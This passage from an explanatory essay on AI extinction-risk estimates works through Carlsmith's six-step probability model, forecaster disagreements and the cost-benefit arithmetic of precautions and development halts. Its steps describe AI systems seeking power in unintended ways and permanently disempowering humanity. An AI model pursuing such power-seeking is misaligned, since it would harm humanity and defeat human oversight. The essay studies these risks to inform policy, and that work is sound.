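The rates are only for comparison, because nobody thinks the danger is the same every year. Christiano gives 4% for the first year, so he must expect the risk to grow. A steady 1.05% a year would add up to 65% over a century, but Hubinger has not claimed this and need not believe it, since the danger could fall sharply if people learned how to align superintelligence.

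### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's report is the best-known attempt to estimate the risk by giving a probability to each step that would lead to it. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. He considered only AI that can plan, understands how power works and outperforms the best humans at things like science, hacking or persuasion. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk.

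| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building a safe version is much harder than building an unsafe one that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways nobody intended, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
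| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to 5.1%.

Suppose rapid progress persuades someone to raise the probability of the first step from 65% to 95%, but leaves the others unchanged. The total rises to 7.5%. Even certainty about the first step would raise it only to 7.9%. Doubling the probability of the third step, which concerns how hard it is to make AI safe, would raise the original total to 10.3%. So faster progress alone could not bring someone who started with Carlsmith's numbers to Hubinger's estimate, even though Carlsmith's total includes disempowerment that leaves people alive.

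The speed of AI progress affects the total far more if the deadline is close. Someone who gave the first step a 10% chance by 2036 and kept Carlsmith's other numbers would get a total of 0.8%. Raising that 10% to 95% would bring the total to 7.5%. Rapid progress could also change the later steps, but that needs a separate argument.

In 2023 a group of superforecasters worked through Carlsmith's steps and gave the first three higher probabilities than he had, including 80% for the arrival of such AI. Yet they put the overall risk at 1%, because they thought it much less likely than he did that the damage would become so large or that humanity would lose control permanently.

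Their answers also show that multiplying the steps can be unreliable. The group's combined answers to the six steps multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the overall risk they gave. Combining different people's answers one step at a time can create some of that gap. Long chains also tend to give answers that are too low, and ten steps at 90% each multiply to just 35%. Carlsmith regards his own product as a lower bound, because disaster could happen without one of the steps, and he would add a percentage point or two.

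As a check, he regrouped the argument into three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He admits this doesn't prove much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. When he tried low and high values for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

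In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates worries that averaging risk estimates can make the danger look more typical than it is. Suppose there are ten equally likely ways the world could be. In nine of them the risk is 0.5%, and in the tenth, where alignment is very hard, it is 50%. The average is about 5.5%, though the risk is probably only 0.5%. Someone who has to decide today should still use the average, because she might be in the tenth world, but she should also put substantial effort into finding out whether she is. Bates's own best estimate of the risk is 1.6%.

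In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate steps, but he must have become more pessimistic about something besides timing, since even certainty on the first step would have given only 7.9%, or just under 10% with his extra two points. In November 2025 Carlsmith (2025) explained in *leaving open philanthropy going to anthropic* why he was taking a job at the company. He put the chance that advanced AI, including Anthropic's, destroys humanity's future in double digits.

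### What a 1% risk would justify

The standard way to use a probability in a decision is to multiply it by what is at stake. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which is more than the number of people who die of all causes in a typical year. A precaution is worth taking if

reduction in probability × loss > cost of the precaution.

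Suppose a programme of safety research and inspections would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9%. In expectation, that would save 8 million lives, not counting future generations. If a life is worth $1 million, far less than American regulators assume, the programme would be worth up to $8 trillion. Even with a 1% chance of working, it would be worth $80 billion.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with an economic model in which an imaginary planner, acting for all of humanity, weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. The planner pays a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and may prefer not to build the technology at all if some risk would remain. The second result depends on how much extra wealth improves people's lives. A big enough boom can make up for a serious chance of extinction if wellbeing keeps rising without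 limit as people get richer, but not if it approaches a ceiling.

They prefer the version with a ceiling because it fits most estimates of how individuals treat risk, though they concede that applying those estimates to the whole species is untested. Without the ceiling, the planner may build the technology but still spends heavily on safety. So their case for safety spending is much more robust than their case against building the technology.

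### Objections to the calculation

The same arithmetic can justify almost anything if it counts people who might live in the future. If there could be 10 quadrillion of them, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction counts as much as ten million certain deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Counting only people alive today removes most of the problem, because the same chance then amounts to eight expected deaths. A 1% chance of extinction is also large enough to take seriously, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that.

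But it is easy to claim a 1% risk. Someone could claim one for a physics experiment or for sending radio signals to aliens, and the formula would require spending trillions of dollars to guard against each. A 1% estimate needs some support beyond the fact that nobody can rule it out. For AI, the behaviour of existing systems provides some of that support, though, as earlier sections showed, it provides little evidence about whether everyone would die.

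A high probability of extinction also doesn't show that any particular precaution would help. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated the problem with an asteroid. If astronomers found one heading for Earth and everyone was sure that a rocket would deflect it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but cancelling the rocket would be madness. A p(doom) of 10% is ambiguous in the same way, because it already includes some guess about what people will do. To judge her bill, the legislator needs one estimate of the risk if it passes and another if it doesn't.

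A bill meant to reduce the risk of extinction could increase it. A national pause might give the lead to a less careful country, and a ban on open models might leave a few people or organizations in control of powerful AI. These effects still matter if the risk is large, because a mistaken policy would then do more harm.

Delaying advanced AI could also lead to deaths, since AI may cure diseases. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, 6 million more people would die for each year of delay, or 0.075% of everyone alive. So a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is 0.75% of the risk if the risk is 10%, 7.5% if it is 1%, and 75% if it is 0.1%.

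On the same assumption, a thirty-year halt would lose 180 million lives, the same expected loss as 2.25 percentage points of extinction risk. That could be justified to avoid a 10% risk, but not a 1% risk, because the halt would then lose more than twice as many lives as it could be expected to save. Someone who cares about the generations that extinction would prevent might still accept a halt that long. Much of the disagreement over long pauses is therefore about ethics, and a better estimate of the probability wouldn't settle it.

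Carlsmith does not believe that the benefits of advanced AI currently justify the risk of anyone building superintelligence, given how little is known about doing it safely.

### Measures at 0.1%, 1% and 10%

A researcher who commented on Marcus's newsletter suggests that people first ask how high the risk would have to be for them to support a given measure, because figures like p(doom) matter only for particular decisions. The table gives rough thresholds based on the calculations above, assuming that the measures work as intended.

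| Measure | If the risk is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better defences against pandemics and hacking | worthwhile | worthwhile | worthwhile |
| Alignment research, outside testing and incident reports | worthwhile | worthwhile on a much larger scale | worthwhile, but probably not enough |
| Legal power to block a dangerous model | only if cheap and hard to abuse | probably worthwhile | clearly worthwhile |
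| Working out how countries could verify a pause | worth a modest effort | worthwhile | urgent |
| One-year halt by all leading developers | very hard to justify | depends on what the year achieves | worthwhile if it removes even a hundredth of the risk |
| Thirty-year halt | no | no, counting only people now alive | only if it removes about a quarter of the risk |

Better defences against pandemics and hacking meet Narayanan and Kapoor's test, since they would be useful even if AI posed no risk of extinction. Most of the testing and reporting meets it too, because it would also catch ordinary faults. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% and someone who puts it at 20% could both vote for all of this while still disagreeing about the risk.

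The exact figure matters most for the halts because they would cause the largest losses, and a government that orders one based on a gut feeling will struggle to justify it to the people who bear those losses. Preparing for a halt would cause much smaller losses. If countries had already worked out how to check that everyone had stopped, they could wait for better evidence and still act on it quickly.

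The timing of the risk affects that choice as much as the percentage does. If a 10% risk were spread over the rest of the century, governments could try the cheaper measures first and see how well they worked. If the same risk fell within the next ten years, a verification method that took fifteen years to negotiate would come too late.
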